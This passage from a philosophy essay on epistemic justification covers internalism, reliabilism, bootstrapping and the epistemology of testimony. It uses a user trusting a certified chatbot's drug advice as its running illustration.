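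The dog is a more serious problem because it seems to know something but cannot satisfy clause 2. One response is to recognise more than one grade of justification. Fumerton, in *Recognizing Levels of Justification*, asks whether philosophers should start with an undemanding kind and add requirements, or start with an ideal kind and remove them. Either way, the dog could have a lower grade. That would not settle which grade a person needs before taking two drugs together, though most people would expect more of her than of the dog.

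Alston also conceded a point that helps Fumerton in the chatbot case. He wrote that a hearer is justified in accepting a speaker's report only if she is justified in supposing that the speaker is justified too. She reaches the facts only through the speaker's access to them. A chatbot user similarly reaches the facts about drugs through something else's output. This concession is hard to reconcile with Alston's generous treatment of the newspaper reader. Philosophers have continued the same dispute about trust in speakers generally.

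### Carroll's regress

A much older argument threatens the idea that a reasoner must add the link to her premises. Lewis Carroll published it as a comic dialogue, and Carroll (1895), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, used an example from Euclid:

- (A) If two things each equal a third, they equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle each equal a third thing.
- (Z) Those two sides equal one another.

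The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not accept that if they are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks him to accept this conditional too, and writes it down as premise C. The Tortoise accepts C, but he can now ask why he should accept that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles adds this as D, and then needs E. When the narrator returns months later, Achilles has written a thousand and one steps and is no closer to finishing.

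The chatbot user faces the same regress if she must state every connection she relies on as a premise. Her premises are that certified chatbots are usually right about drugs and that a certified chatbot called this combination safe. She concludes that the combination is probably safe. If she adds "if both premises are true, the combination is probably safe", she still has to infer the conclusion from the three premises. Adding another conditional would give her a fourth premise and the same problem.

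Unlike Euclid's premises, hers could be true without making the conclusion probable in her case. Perhaps she is asking about a child's dose and knows that certified chatbots often get those wrong. So a person who accepts her premises but hesitates over the conclusion may be sensible, unlike the Tortoise. The user could deal with this doubt by adding the premise that her question is an ordinary one, which is a further fact about the world and starts no regress. The regress begins only if she must *also* add the premise that her premises support her conclusion.

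Carroll's argument therefore defeats the general rule that every connection a reasoner relies on must be one of her premises, so that rule cannot support the explicit-inference requirement. But the requirement itself applies to only one connection, the factual link, and a user can state that link as a premise and draw her conclusion without adding further premises.

Its defenders must then explain why the factual link has to be a premise when the inferential step does not. They could say that the factual link varies between markets, so people have to find out whether it holds, while anyone who understands the premises can see what they support. Their opponents can reply that a good habit could replace the premise. Shea, in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, points out that someone can be disposed to move directly from "this is a whale" to "this is a mammal" without using a general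 premise. The habit works because all whales are mammals. A user in the strict market might likewise move directly from "certified" to "correct" and usually be right.

Fumerton would find a missing premise here too. He says that when people infer from red litmus paper that a solution is acidic, they rely on an unstated belief that the two go together, not on a special rule. Whether a given person has such a belief or only a habit seems to be a psychological question, and Carroll's regress does not settle it.

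Carroll's argument does not refute the justified-link requirement either, since a user can have justification for a claim without using it as a premise. But the requirement faces a different regress. Suppose the user's justification for believing in the link is the audit. By clause 2, she then needs justification for believing that the audit's results make the link probable. If she gets that from other evidence, clause 2 applies to that evidence too. Unless some justification does not come from inference, she will need infinitely many chains of reasoning, each infinitely long.

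Fumerton's principle can avoid this if people know without inference that some kinds of evidence make some conclusions probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this idea as unpopular but not absurd. Huemer rejects the principle because he thinks it leads to scepticism about all inference.

Carroll's regress does not refute the understanding requirement either, as long as understanding is more than accepting another statement. The Tortoise accepts statement after statement and never draws the conclusion. Similarly, a user might be able to recite that the testers keep their questions secret, yet have no idea what this implies about her chatbot. The regress does not affect the demands for tracking and the absence of defeaters, because neither requires adding premises.

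### Bergmann's dilemma

Michael Bergmann's book *Justification without Awareness* (2006) brings the threat of a regress together with the case of Norman. It concerns all views that require a believer to be aware of something that contributes to her justification. Hasan (2011), in *Classical Foundationalism and Bergmann’s Dilemma for Internalism*, explains that Bergmann distinguishes *strong* awareness, which involves conceiving of that thing as relevant to the truth of the belief, from *weak* awareness, which does not. The argument can take this form:

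1. Internalists require either strong or weak awareness of something that helps to justify the belief.
2. If they require strong awareness, the believer must judge that this thing is relevant to the truth of her belief. That judgment needs justification, which requires another judgment of relevance, and so on without end.
3. If they require only weak awareness, she can meet the requirement even though the truth of her belief is an accident from her own point of view, as it was for Norman.
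4. Internalists introduced the requirement in order to rule out such accidents.
5. So the requirement either leads to an endless regress or loses its main motivation.

The user who trusts the blue badge illustrates step 3, because she is aware of the badge but not of any reason why it should matter. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Justification Without Awareness* makes a similar point about someone who is directly aware of the fact that makes her belief true but does not realise that it does. To an internalist, this person's position seems no better than if the fact had simply caused the belief.

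BonJour's earlier work illustrates step 2. He required a believer to have access both to the feature that justifies her belief and to the fact that beliefs with this feature are likely to be true. In the 1980s he used this requirement to argue against *foundationalism*, the view that some beliefs are justified without support from others. He preferred *coherentism*, the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together. But by the same requirement, a coherentist would have to be justified in believing that her beliefs fit together and that this makes them likely to be true. BonJour later became a foundationalist.

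One internalist reply appeals to *direct acquaintance*, the immediate awareness people seem to have of their own pain. Fumerton holds that a person can be acquainted with a thought, with the fact that makes it true, and with the correspondence between them. Acquaintance is not a judgment, so it needs no justification and starts no regress. But it is also supposed to change how things look to the believer, so that she is no longer like Norman. An internalist can likewise say that a person making an inference can be acquainted with the support her premises give to her conclusion. Bergmann answers that acquaintance gives her no assurance unless she also has a justified belief that the correspondence holds, and that requiring this belief would restart the regress.

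The reply is convincing for simple logic. Someone who sees that a light is either red or green, and that it is not red, can see that it must be green, and it would be strange to call her conclusion an accident from her own point of view. The reply is much less convincing for certificates, because the factual link is a pattern across many systems and thousands of answers, and nobody is directly acquainted with such a pattern. Acquaintance might get a user from the audit's results to a conclusion about her chatbot, but she would still need the audit.

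Other internalists resist step 2. Fales, in *Turtle epistemology* (2014), defends strong awareness. One way to defend it is to deny that an endless series of justifications is a problem. People already have infinitely many justified beliefs: that 2 is greater than 1, that 3 is greater than 1, and so on. An endless series is easier to accept in arithmetic, where one simple rule produces every member, but it is harder to see where a user would get endlessly many different reasons for trusting a testing body. Rogers and Matheson, in *Bergmann's dilemma*, argue that some versions of internalism avoid the regress and others avoid the comparison with Norman.

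*How Seemings Resolve Bergmann's Dilemma for Internalism* relies on *seemings*, states in which something strikes a person as true. A seeming is not a belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length. Chris Tucker has used seemings to weaken clause 2, so that it may be enough if the connection between evidence and conclusion *seems* to the believer to hold. The believer then has more than Norman has, but hasn't made a judgment that needs its own justification.

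But seemings can have bad causes. In the philosopher Susanna Siegel's example, Jill fears that Jack is angry with her, and her fear makes him look angry to her. Many philosophers doubt that this appearance justifies her in believing that he is angry. Similarly, a seal could seem authoritative to a user merely because a designer chose a dignified typeface, and an appearance produced that way seems a poor substitute for evidence.

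### Taking and the feeling of reliability

Paul Boghossian asked what makes a transition between thoughts an inference. He imagined a man who, whenever he thinks "I'm having so much fun", finds himself thinking that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second because of what it is about, but the second does not seem to him to follow. Boghossian concluded that a person infers something only if she *takes* her premises to support it. On this account, a user who thinks of the seal and then finds herself believing the answer has not inferred it unless she takes the seal to support it.

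If taking were a conscious belief that the premises support the conclusion, it could become one more premise, and Carroll's regress would return. As Shea explains, Boghossian avoids this by treating the belief as tacit. It guides the person's reasoning without being in mind, as a goal can guide an activity, and she can state it if challenged. The user who read the audit fits this description if she could say, when asked, that certified chatbots do better on drug questions and that this is why she believed the answer.

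But taking is a condition for inferring, and an inference can meet that condition and still be bad. The fortune-teller's client, for example, takes a short lifeline to support her conclusion about Fred. So Boghossian's condition does not replace clause 2, even if it describes something the believer must do with her premises.

Shea objects that requiring even a tacit belief demands too much. Many adults could not explain why a simple inference is good, and young children lack the concepts to try. He also considers Hilary Kornblith's opposite view, that real reasoning differs from mere reaction in its flexibility and needs no reflection. This account leaves out the sense people often have that a conclusion follows. Shea proposes that this sense is a *feeling of reliability*, which accompanies the step from premises to conclusion and roughly matches how reliable steps of that kind are. When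 the feeling is weak, people hesitate, look for more information or think again. People can have this feeling without having the concept of reliability.

Psychologists have found similar feelings elsewhere. In a typical experiment, people watch scattered moving dots, say whether most are going left or right, and then report how confident they are. Their confidence is a broadly reliable guide to their accuracy. In studies of reasoning, people who feel surer of their first answer spend less effort checking it. These experiments measure how people feel about a decision or a conclusion. They make plausible Shea's hypothesis that the inferential step has a feeling of its own, but they don't test it directly.

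Shea uses the feeling to stop the regress. It gives the person some check on her own reasoning, but she does not need a further check on the feeling, which only has to be reliable enough. The believer therefore needs more than process reliabilism requires, but the standard for the feeling is still external. The view would fit the case of Alston's dog, whose expectation of a walk presumably grew stronger each time the chain led to one.

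How well this works for the chatbot user depends on what has trained her feeling. Shea thinks the main influences are contradictions, disappointed expectations and other people's reactions. Someone who follows a recommended route soon learns whether it was right, but a wrong answer about drugs may do no noticeable harm, or harm that she blames on something else. Her feeling will then probably depend more on how easily the inference comes to her and whether her friends trust the same seal. Shea accepts that ease is misleading in some kinds of problem, such as those where the obvious answer is wrong.

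### Pryor and Wright on prior justification

Clause 1 also raises the question of trust in sources. The user believes that the page shows a seal because she seems to see one, and philosophers disagree about whether she must already have justification for trusting her eyes. In 2000 James Pryor defended a view he called *dogmatism*, on which she does not need that prior justification. On this view, if she seems to see a seal on the page and has no defeater, she has some justification for believing it is there. She could lose that justification by learning that her screen is faulty, but she does not first need a reason to believe that it is working.

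Crispin Wright holds that her experience supports the belief only if she already has warrant for accepting that her senses are not thoroughly deceiving her. He does not require her to have investigated this, which she could hardly do without using her senses. He thinks she can have an *entitlement*, a warrant that does not require her to collect evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* discusses Wright alongside Fred Dretske, Tyler Burge and Christopher Peacocke, and notes that entitlement allows for warranted beliefs whose warrant does not come from other beliefs. Pryor and Wright can therefore agree that the user is justified in believing that there is a seal, but they disagree about whether her justification depends on a prior warrant to trust her senses.

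Neither view extends easily from eyesight to certificates. Philosophers usually defend dogmatism for perception, where things simply look a certain way. A user can see the seal on the page, but she cannot see that systems with the seal are accurate. Wright reserves entitlement for assumptions on which a whole area of inquiry depends, such as that there is a physical world. The honesty of a testing body is not such an assumption, because people can investigate it while still trusting their senses, their memories and other institutions. So a user may be justified in believing that the seal is there without having checked her eyesight. But if her belief in the answer depends on justification for trusting the seal, she must get that justification from evidence such as the audit.

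## 1986 to 2005: must the signal be reliably chosen, and can it be checked?

Few users have read an audit, and most who trust certificates do so because a teacher, a newspaper or an advertisement once told them to. In his 1986 book *Epistemology and Cognition*, Goldman argued that whether such a habit justifies a belief depends partly on how the person acquired it. He distinguished *processes*, such as seeing and remembering, from *methods*, such as algorithms and rules of thumb. Alston's *Goldman on Epistemic Justification* describes this as more or less the difference between native and acquired abilities. "Believe certified systems" is a method. Goldman proposed that a learned method justifies a belief only if the believer acquired it through a process that tends to yield reliable methods. *Metareliability* is the tendency of a selection process to pick reliable methods or signals.

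Rabinowitz (2005), in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, explains that Goldman recognised two levels of justification. Reliable processes give a belief primary justification, reliable methods give it secondary justification, and a fully justified belief needs more than primary justification. Rabinowitz also gives an example of why it matters how a belief is acquired. Henry copies from a friend's notes that the area of a circle is πr², and he can recite the proof. He would have copied the false claim that the electron has a positive charge just as readily. His belief about the circle seems unjustified, although it is true and he has a proof of it.

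However, Henry not only copies whatever the notes contain but also does not understand the proof. If the notes were nearly always right, his copying would matter much less, but he still would not understand the proof. So the example supports a requirement to understand one's evidence at least as much as it supports Goldman's requirement on acquisition.

### Two users with the same rule

A cleaner test keeps understanding out of it. Ruth and Leo both follow the rule "believe certified systems" in the strict market, where it gives them a correct answer about 83% of the time. Neither knows how the testing body works. Ruth takes her rules about medicine from a professional body of pharmacists, and 85 in 100 of its rules are reliable. Leo takes his from advertisements, where only 30 in 100 are reliable, and happens on one of the good ones. (All these figures are invented.)

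Under Goldman's 1979 theory, Ruth and Leo are equally justified if the relevant process is "believe certified systems". A reliabilist could separate them by describing the process more broadly, as following rules from a particular source. Suppose that reliable rules lead to correct answers 83% of the time and unreliable ones 55%. Following the pharmacists' rules then leads to correct answers about 79% of the time (0.85 × 83% + 0.15 × 55%), and following advertised rules about 63%. Ruth is therefore better justified than Leo, but Leo may be justified too, because 63% is still above one half.

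The 1986 condition separates Ruth and Leo more sharply, because it counts reliable rules rather than true beliefs. Most of the rules from Ruth's source are reliable, and most of those from Leo's are not. It doesn't help Leo that the only rule he ever took from an advertisement was a good one. Alston remarks that a highly unreliable instrument may give an accurate reading the one time somebody uses it, so its reliability must depend on how it would do over a long and varied run of cases.

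It is less clear how high the rate has to be. Alston objects to a single minimum for all processes, because people expect less success in working out someone's motives than in seeing what is in front of them. He would keep an absolute minimum but often require more, depending on what experience shows a process can achieve. Laypeople find it hard to choose sources of medical advice, so a source with 60 good rules in 100 might pass on his approach, though Leo's source would be hard to defend on any approach.

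Someone might also object that a good rule's origin doesn't matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Linda Zagzebski's remark that a good espresso is no better for having come from a reliable machine. She was criticising the idea that a reliable origin makes a true belief more valuable, but the point seems to apply to rules too. Goldman's defender can answer that Ruth's habit is more likely than Leo's to stay reliable. If the testing body became corrupt, the pharmacists would probably withdraw their rule, while the advertisers would probably keep repeating it. It is less clear whether this makes Ruth better justified today.

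### Whether a third level is needed

Suppose Ruth chose the pharmacists over Leo's advertisements by tossing a coin. A coin toss picks the good source only half the time, so she was lucky to get it. If Leo's luck in getting a good rule counts against him, Ruth's luck in getting a good source seems to count against her too. That suggests a third requirement, on how people choose the sources of their rules, and perhaps a fourth after it.

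The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same worry about requiring a second, reliably formed belief, which Goldman had declined to do in 1979. Anyone who requires a second level of belief may then require a third, and so on without end. Goldman's condition on methods is less exposed to this worry because it concerns how a person actually acquired her methods, and that history is finite. Ruth may have learned at school to trust professional bodies, and from her parents to trust her school, but at first she had only her innate abilities. So a defender can require a good origin for every learned method, including the coin toss, without starting an endless series.

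The series then ends in innate ways of learning. In *Cognition and Epistemic Reliability*, a commentary on Goldman, Hatfield (1986) doubted that these have any reliability of their own. He granted that one would have to test the "method-fixer" as well as whatever fixes beliefs, but argued that theories of learning put no limit on the content or truth of what people learn. He compared human learners to a general-purpose machine, whose reliability depends on its program, and thought that culture supplies most of that program.

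Suppose Ruth and Leo both have an innate tendency to adopt the rules that people around them approve of. Ruth grew up among pharmacists, where 85 in 100 of the rules adopted this way are reliable, and Leo among advertisers, where 30 are. If the theory assesses the tendency separately in each place, Leo is unjustified because of where he grew up, which was also a matter of luck. If it gives the two places equal weight, the rate is 57.5 in 100 for both people, so the theory no longer distinguishes between them. Hatfield concluded that Goldman would have to evaluate the methods that societies teach instead. This seems right for certificates, since very few people work out for themselves which ones to trust.

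### Methods that a person may justifiably think reliable

Weiner (2005), in *Why Does Justification Matter?*, considers what a believer has reason to think about her method, wherever she got it. He calls his account *meta-reliabilist*. On it, a person's belief is justified if and only if

1. she arrived at it, or sustains it, by some procedure,
2. she would be justified in believing that the procedure is reliable, if she did believe this, and
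3. nothing overrides this justification.

Weiner contrasts justification with *reliabilist warrant*, which replaces the second condition with a requirement that the procedure actually be reliable. Suppose two people in different worlds have had the same experiences, and each has just looked at a clock that reads six. One clock works and the other has stopped, so only the person with the working clock is warranted in believing that it is six o'clock. Weiner wants justification to depend entirely on experience (in which he includes background knowledge), so he must say that both people are justified or that neither is.

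Weiner's second condition is close to the justified-link requirement. The user need not have a belief about certificates, as long as she would be justified in holding one. But Weiner offers his conditions as sufficient too, so he does not require the certificate to track competence. On his account, the careful user whom forgers deceived is justified, unlike the user who simply likes blue badges.

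His account separates Ruth from Leo only if their experience differs in the right way. It ordinarily does, because adults know that advertisers have products to sell. But if Leo's advertisement reproduced a genuine audit in full and he read it carefully, he would be justified in believing that the rule is reliable, perhaps more so than Ruth, who read no audit. Goldman's verdict is less certain here. Leo's rate is still 30 in 100 if he adopts advertised rules whether or not they come with an audit, but it may be far higher if he adopts only those with sound audits. So the generality problem returns at the second level.

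Alston had argued that warrant matters more than justification of this sort. If a person's grounds are inadequate, her belief is "not a good move in the truth-seeking game", however good her reasons for trusting those grounds. Weiner replies that if leading to truth were all that mattered, the best property for a belief would be truth itself, and warrant would come second. Alston avoids this result by insisting that justification depend partly on the believer's perspective. Weiner takes that further and proposes two standards for an epistemic property: how far it guarantees truth, and how far it depends only on information available to the believer. He argues, by an analogy with advice, that justification meets the second standard completely and the first to a large extent. Advice to believe only true answers, for instance, would be useless to a chatbot user who cannot tell which answers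 are true.

Weiner acknowledges that his definition of "justified" uses the word itself. Ruth is justified in following her rule if she would be justified in believing it reliable. That belief would be justified if she could reach it by a procedure, such as trusting the pharmacists, that she would be justified in believing reliable, and so on. Nobody has to work through this series, because the further beliefs are hypothetical, but nothing in it settles whether Ruth is justified. Weiner responds by defining justification by the believer's experience alone, then arguing that justification in this sense meets the original conditions. On that approach, Ruth's justification comes from what she has seen, read and heard.

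### Animal and reflective knowledge

Sosa, in *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue*, accepts both kinds of assessment. He calls a belief *apt* if it comes from an intellectual virtue, an ability to be mostly right about some range of questions in certain conditions and a certain environment. He calls it *justified* only if it fits coherently into the believer's own view of her beliefs and where they come from. *Animal knowledge* requires apt belief, and *reflective knowledge* also requires that the belief be justified.

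If following a good rule counts as an ability of this kind, Leo's true beliefs about drugs can be animal knowledge in the strict market. They are not reflective knowledge if he has no idea why advertised rules should be any good. Sosa describes a strong form of *meta-justification*, in which the believer attributes her belief to an ability, has a view of how she acquired it, and can explain why an ability acquired that way is bound to be reliable. Ruth would have something like this if she knew how the pharmacists test their rules before publishing them. Goldman requires only that a method have a good origin, while this form of meta-justification also requires the believer to have a view about that origin.

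Sosa doubts that still higher levels would guarantee justification. He imagines demons who implant beliefs in a victim by casting dice and, by coincidence, produce a perfectly coherent set. The victim has beliefs about the sources of his beliefs, beliefs about those beliefs, and so on for more levels than humans normally reach. Yet if his beliefs have no systematic connection with his experience, something is still wrong with him. Similarly, a user could have an impeccable account of the testing body, its supervisors and their supervisors, and still be unjustified in trusting a particular chatbot if the thought that it was certified just popped into her head.

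A broader view has practical value. Sosa notes that an adult who knows something about nutrition and perception can presumably tell what is edible more reliably than an infant who merely senses food. Likewise, a user who knows what her certificate covers might notice that it has expired. For Sosa, then, a reflective user may be right more often than Leo, as well as better able to defend herself.

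### Using a source to test itself

If Ruth checks the pharmacists' record, she will need to trust whoever compiled it. The *metareliability problem* is how to justify trust in a signal without needing an endless series of further signals to support it. The label isn't standard in epistemology, but epistemologists discuss parts of the problem under other names, including epistemic circularity and bootstrapping.

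Roderick Firth raised a version of this objection in 1981 against theories that tie justification to truth. To find out which rules tend to produce true beliefs, a person must first identify some true beliefs, which she can do only by using rules she already accepts. Rabinowitz reports Goldman's reply that every criterion for good rules has this difficulty, because people must use their own cognitive processes to apply it. Rabinowitz adds that reliabilism states what *would* make a belief justified, and it can be right even if nobody can verify which rules qualify. This defends the theory but doesn't help a user decide whether to trust a certificate.

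Reasoning is *epistemically circular* when it relies on a source to establish that the same source is reliable. Sosna describes a person who doubts her perception and tests it. She looks at her desk, believes she sees a coffee mug, and concludes that her perception is working. She does the same with a clock on the wall, and after enough successes she infers that her perception is reliable. Her argument is not circular in the ordinary logical sense, because its conclusion is not one of its premises. Goldman, in *An Epistemological Approach to Argumentation*, similarly holds that epistemic circularity is not a formal defect, though it may be objectionable on epistemological grounds.

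Alston defended such reasoning for basic sources such as sense perception. He held that a source must be reliable to justify beliefs, but that a person need not first establish its reliability. If the woman's perception is reliable, her beliefs about the mug and the clock are justified, and she can use them as premises. Sosna raises the worry that the same procedure seems to let a crystal ball's announcements support its own reliability. Under Alston's requirement, an unreliable crystal ball's announcements would justify nothing, but its owner could go through the same steps and would notice no difference. Fumerton would ban epistemic circularity altogether. But if, as Sosna argues, there is no other way to support the reliability of a basic source, then under such a ban nobody could be justified in believing that perception is reliable.

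A chatbot is not a basic source, because a user can check its answers against a reference book or with a pharmacist. She therefore can't excuse a circular test by saying that no other test is possible.

### The fuel gauge and the twenty answers

Jonathan Vogel turned this kind of reasoning into an objection to reliabilism in 2000. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge indicates, although she has no prior reason to think it reliable. She reasons as follows:

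1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge is accurate on this occasion.
4. The gauge has been accurate on many occasions, so it is generally reliable.

If the gauge works, steps 1 and 2 come from reliable processes, and the rest is deduction and induction, which are also reliable. Reliabilism therefore seems to imply that Roxanne is justified in believing step 4, even though she got step 2 from the gauge itself and has never checked the gauge against anything else. Critics call this *bootstrapping* and think no theory should allow a person to learn so easily that a source is reliable.

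A chatbot user can do the same thing. She asks 20 questions about drugs, believes all 20 answers and then marks them against what she now believes. The score is 20 out of 20 whether or not the chatbot is competent. Suppose (with new invented figures) that 30% of chatbots are competent, and that competent ones get 90% of such questions right while the rest get 60%. The probability that hers is competent is 30% before the test and still 30% after the perfect score.

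An independent answer key changes this. If the questions are independent of one another and the key is correct, the probability of 18 or more right answers is

- for a 90% system, 190(0.9)¹⁸(0.1)² + 20(0.9)¹⁹(0.1) + (0.9)²⁰ ≈ 0.68
- for a 60% system, 190(0.6)¹⁸(0.4)² + 20(0.6)¹⁹(0.4) + (0.6)²⁰ ≈ 0.004

A score of 18 or higher is nearly 190 times as likely from a competent system as from an incompetent one. It raises the probability that the system is competent from 30% to about 99%, while a lower score reduces it to about 12%.

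Checks can also be partly independent. Suppose she marks the answers with a second chatbot from the same developer, which agrees with the first whenever the first is right and also repeats nine in ten of its mistakes. The second chatbot will then mark 18 or more answers correct for almost any system:

| How she marks the answers | Chance of 18 or more, 90% system | Chance of 18 or more, 60% system | Probability of competence after such a score |
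|---|---|---|---|
| By the chatbot itself | 1 | 1 | 30% |
| By the second chatbot | 0.999 | 0.96 | 31% |
| By an independent key | 0.68 | 0.004 | 99% |

The key does so much better because it can disagree with the chatbot when the chatbot is wrong.

### Externalist replies

Cohen argued in 2002 that bootstrapping is a problem for any theory on which a source can justify a person's beliefs before the person has justification for thinking the source reliable. This includes theories other than reliabilism, such as Pryor's dogmatism about perception. James Van Cleve added in 2003 that theories which allow no such sources seem to lead to wide-ranging scepticism. Externalists can therefore say that most of their opponents also need to explain what is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning without denying that the beliefs she starts from are justified.

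The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two later explanations of the fault. One is that she conducts a *no lose investigation*, which could never count against the claim. The self-marked test is a clear example, since no chatbot could score below 20.

The other proposal, from Jonathan Weisberg, is that her reasoning involves *epistemic feedback*. This occurs when an argument's intermediate conclusions make its final conclusion more probable than the original premises do. In the chatbot case, the premises are that the chatbot gave these 20 answers, and given only those premises, the probability that it is competent stays at 30%. The intermediate conclusions are that all 20 answers were correct, which would raise the probability to about 99.9% if she had learned this independently. But she inferred it from the answers themselves, so she isn't entitled to the higher figure.

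Either proposal lets an externalist say that Roxanne is justified in believing that her tank is full but not in concluding that her gauge is reliable. The first may be too strict. A general ban on no-lose investigations would rule out Alston's defence of perception, since the test with the mug and the clock could not have counted against perception either. Tests that compare sight with touch avoid this fault because the two can disagree, but they still rely on perception as a whole.

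Another reply treats instruments differently from basic sources like eyesight and memory. If nobody can gain justification from a fuel gauge without some prior reason to trust it, Roxanne's reasoning already fails at step 2. Perception would still need no such reason, so this reply would avoid Van Cleve's scepticism. An externalist who gives it accepts the justified-link requirement for gauges and certificates, and stays an externalist only about basic sources.

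An independent check can also make up for a badly chosen source. Suppose Leo tests a wide range of certified chatbots on questions with known answers, and they do well. He then has good reason to keep a rule he first took from an advertisement. The test would probably have led him to drop a bad rule, so keeping the rule because of it seems to satisfy the aim of Goldman's condition. He still trusts whoever wrote the answer key, though he can compare the key with another reference book. He can't check perception as a whole independently, because he would have to use his eyes to read the results.

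## 1990 to 2025: trusting speakers and credentialed experts

Leo has to take the word of whoever wrote his answer key, and most users have to take somebody's word for what a certificate means. Philosophers call this *testimony*, a word they use whenever one person tells another something, not only for statements in court. A seal is testimony too, because the testing body uses it to tell users that a system has passed. (Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is testimony, but one can still try out their theories of trust on it.)

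### What a hearer needs

*Reductionists*, who follow David Hume, hold that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if she has positive reasons, not themselves based on testimony, to think him reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, global reductionists require reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable, while local reductionists require reasons to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion.

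C. A. J. Coady argued in 1992 that the global demand cannot be met. To check what Alice says, a person may need Bill's word, and to check Bill she may need Carly's. This chain either leads back to Alice or always requires another witness. And no one has personally confirmed more than a tiny part of what they believe about history or medicine. The local demand is easier to meet, since a person can visit a friend and see the puppy he said he had bought. But it seems too hard for a three-year-old who believes her parents, or for a traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) suggests that the child may have more evidence than critics allow. She first hears people talk about things she can see them looking at, such as the cat, and could conclude that speakers usually know what they are talking about.

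Coady and Tyler Burge instead hold that a hearer may believe what she is told by default. Burge's *acceptance principle* of 1993 entitles a person to accept anything intelligible that someone presents as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. She need not understand this entitlement or even be able to find out that she has it. Burge argues that she has it because a source who presents intelligible content as true is presumably rational. Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, reads him as saying that only reasons available to the hearer can cancel the entitlement. She must not ignore the reasons she has, but she need not watch for others.

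Elizabeth Fricker complained in 1994 that such views are "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She holds that a hearer must *monitor* the speaker, meaning that the hearer would notice and respond to any signs of dishonesty or incompetence. Sanford Goldberg's character Polyanna, who believes everything anyone tells her, shows what this requirement adds to Burge's principle. When Polyanna believes an honest speaker whom she has no reason to doubt, she satisfies the principle, but she would have believed him even if she had had excellent reasons for doubt. Goldberg and Fricker conclude that she is not justified.

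Jennifer Lackey thinks that the speaker must be reliable and that the hearer must have positive reasons, though these need only be strong enough to make relying on the speaker not irrational. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, she supports the second condition with a story in which an alien drops what looks like a diary in English. The finder has no evidence for or against the language being English or the alien being serious, and Lackey thinks it would be irresponsible to believe the diary. Christopher Green responds with the case of someone suddenly transported to a strange place, who seems to see objects through a window that, for all she knows, is a screen showing a magnified picture of something far away. If she can trust her eyes there without special reasons, he argues, it is unclear why the finder cannot trust the diary.

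In the drug case, Burge would allow the user to believe the seal, and also the chatbot's answer if it counts as testimony, unless she has a stronger reason for doubt. But the seal certifies only that the system passed a test. To conclude that systems which pass are usually right, she needs someone else's word or evidence of her own. Fricker would also require her to be alert enough to notice and hesitate if the certificate had expired or the answer contradicted the leaflet in the packet.

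On Lackey's view, the user must have some reason for trusting the certificate, such as the audit, and the chatbot must be competent. In the strict market of the earlier example, about a third of certified systems are incompetent. Two users who have read the same audit and seen the same seal could therefore differ in justification because one happened to open an incompetent chatbot. Of the three views, Lackey's comes closest to combining the tracking requirement with the justified-link requirement, although her condition on the speaker applies to the individual source, not the whole certified group.

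### Whether monitoring works

Monitoring would be exhausting if it had to be conscious. In *Unreliable Testimony*, Fricker requires only that the hearer have an effective *filter*, which may work through her beliefs about the speaker or entirely outside her awareness. Goldberg suggests that people constantly and unconsciously compare what they hear with what they already believe, and reflect only when the two conflict. A user might stop at the phrase "forty tablets a day" before she could say what bothered her. A monitoring requirement is much weaker than the explicit-inference requirement because the user need not use any belief about the source as a premise.

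It is less clear that people have such a filter. Michaelian (2012), in *(Social) Metacognition and (Self-)Trust*, cites experiments in which people who watched speakers and judged whether they were lying were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The real signs of lying are few and weak, and people look for the wrong ones. In a survey covering 75 countries, by far the most common belief was that liars look away, but liars do not do this more than honest people. People are no better at detecting lies from their spouses and relatives than from strangers. Michaelian thinks that conscious checking seldom helps, since hearers often know little about a speaker, and someone who has been honest before may still lie when the situation changes.

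People also tend to assume honesty. Michaelian uses a model by the communication researchers Hee Sun Park and Timothy Levine, in which hearers accept 77.9% of honest statements and see through only 34.9% of lies. If a proportion *b* of all statements are honest, and honest statements are true, the proportion of true beliefs among those the hearer forms is

0.779*b* / (0.779*b* + 0.651(1 − *b*)).

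The formula gives these results:

| Honest statements | True beliefs if she accepts everything | True beliefs if she monitors |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 29% |
| 50% | 50% | 54% |
| 75% | 75% | 78% |
| 90% | 90% | 92% |

For this small gain, the monitoring hearer rejects many honest statements. When 90% of statements are honest, the hearer rejects about 234 in every 1,000, and 199 of those are honest. Michaelian concludes that people accept statements by default rather than monitoring all the time, and become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as the odd behaviour of an unusually bad liar.

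Fricker replies that these experiments do not show how well people spot lies in ordinary life. Researchers who filled a room with holograms and trick mirrors would find that visitors made many mistakes, but they could not conclude that eyesight is unreliable elsewhere. Similarly, a teenager called Ella can spot lies among her old friends, who rarely lie and do it badly, but the same skill fails her when she moves to a school full of practised liars. Fricker thinks that people may use their knowledge of everyday social life to screen speakers in ways that short videos of strangers do not test. The findings about spouses and relatives count against the idea that people would do better with speakers they know, though these findings also concern catching lies as people tell them.

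None of this evidence bears very directly on chatbots. A chatbot's answer comes without a face or a tone of voice, and the user mainly worries that it is mistaken, not that anyone is lying to her. That leaves her to check whether the answer fits what she already knows, and Herbert accepts that the lie-detection experiments do not test this kind of check. It might work well for someone who knows medicine well, but a layperson asking about two drugs usually has few beliefs that a wrong answer would contradict.

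### The redundancy challenge

Even a hearer with a working filter may not need it. Herbert directs his *redundancy challenge* at reliabilists who require monitoring on the ground that belief in testimony would be unreliable without it. His argument can take this form:

1. For a reliabilist, what makes a way of forming beliefs good is its tendency to produce true beliefs in the environment where people use it.
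2. In our environment, speakers mostly tell the truth.
3. So a hearer who understands and accepts what people say, without monitoring them, will mostly form true beliefs.
4. So monitoring is not needed for reliability, and reliabilists cannot require it on that ground.
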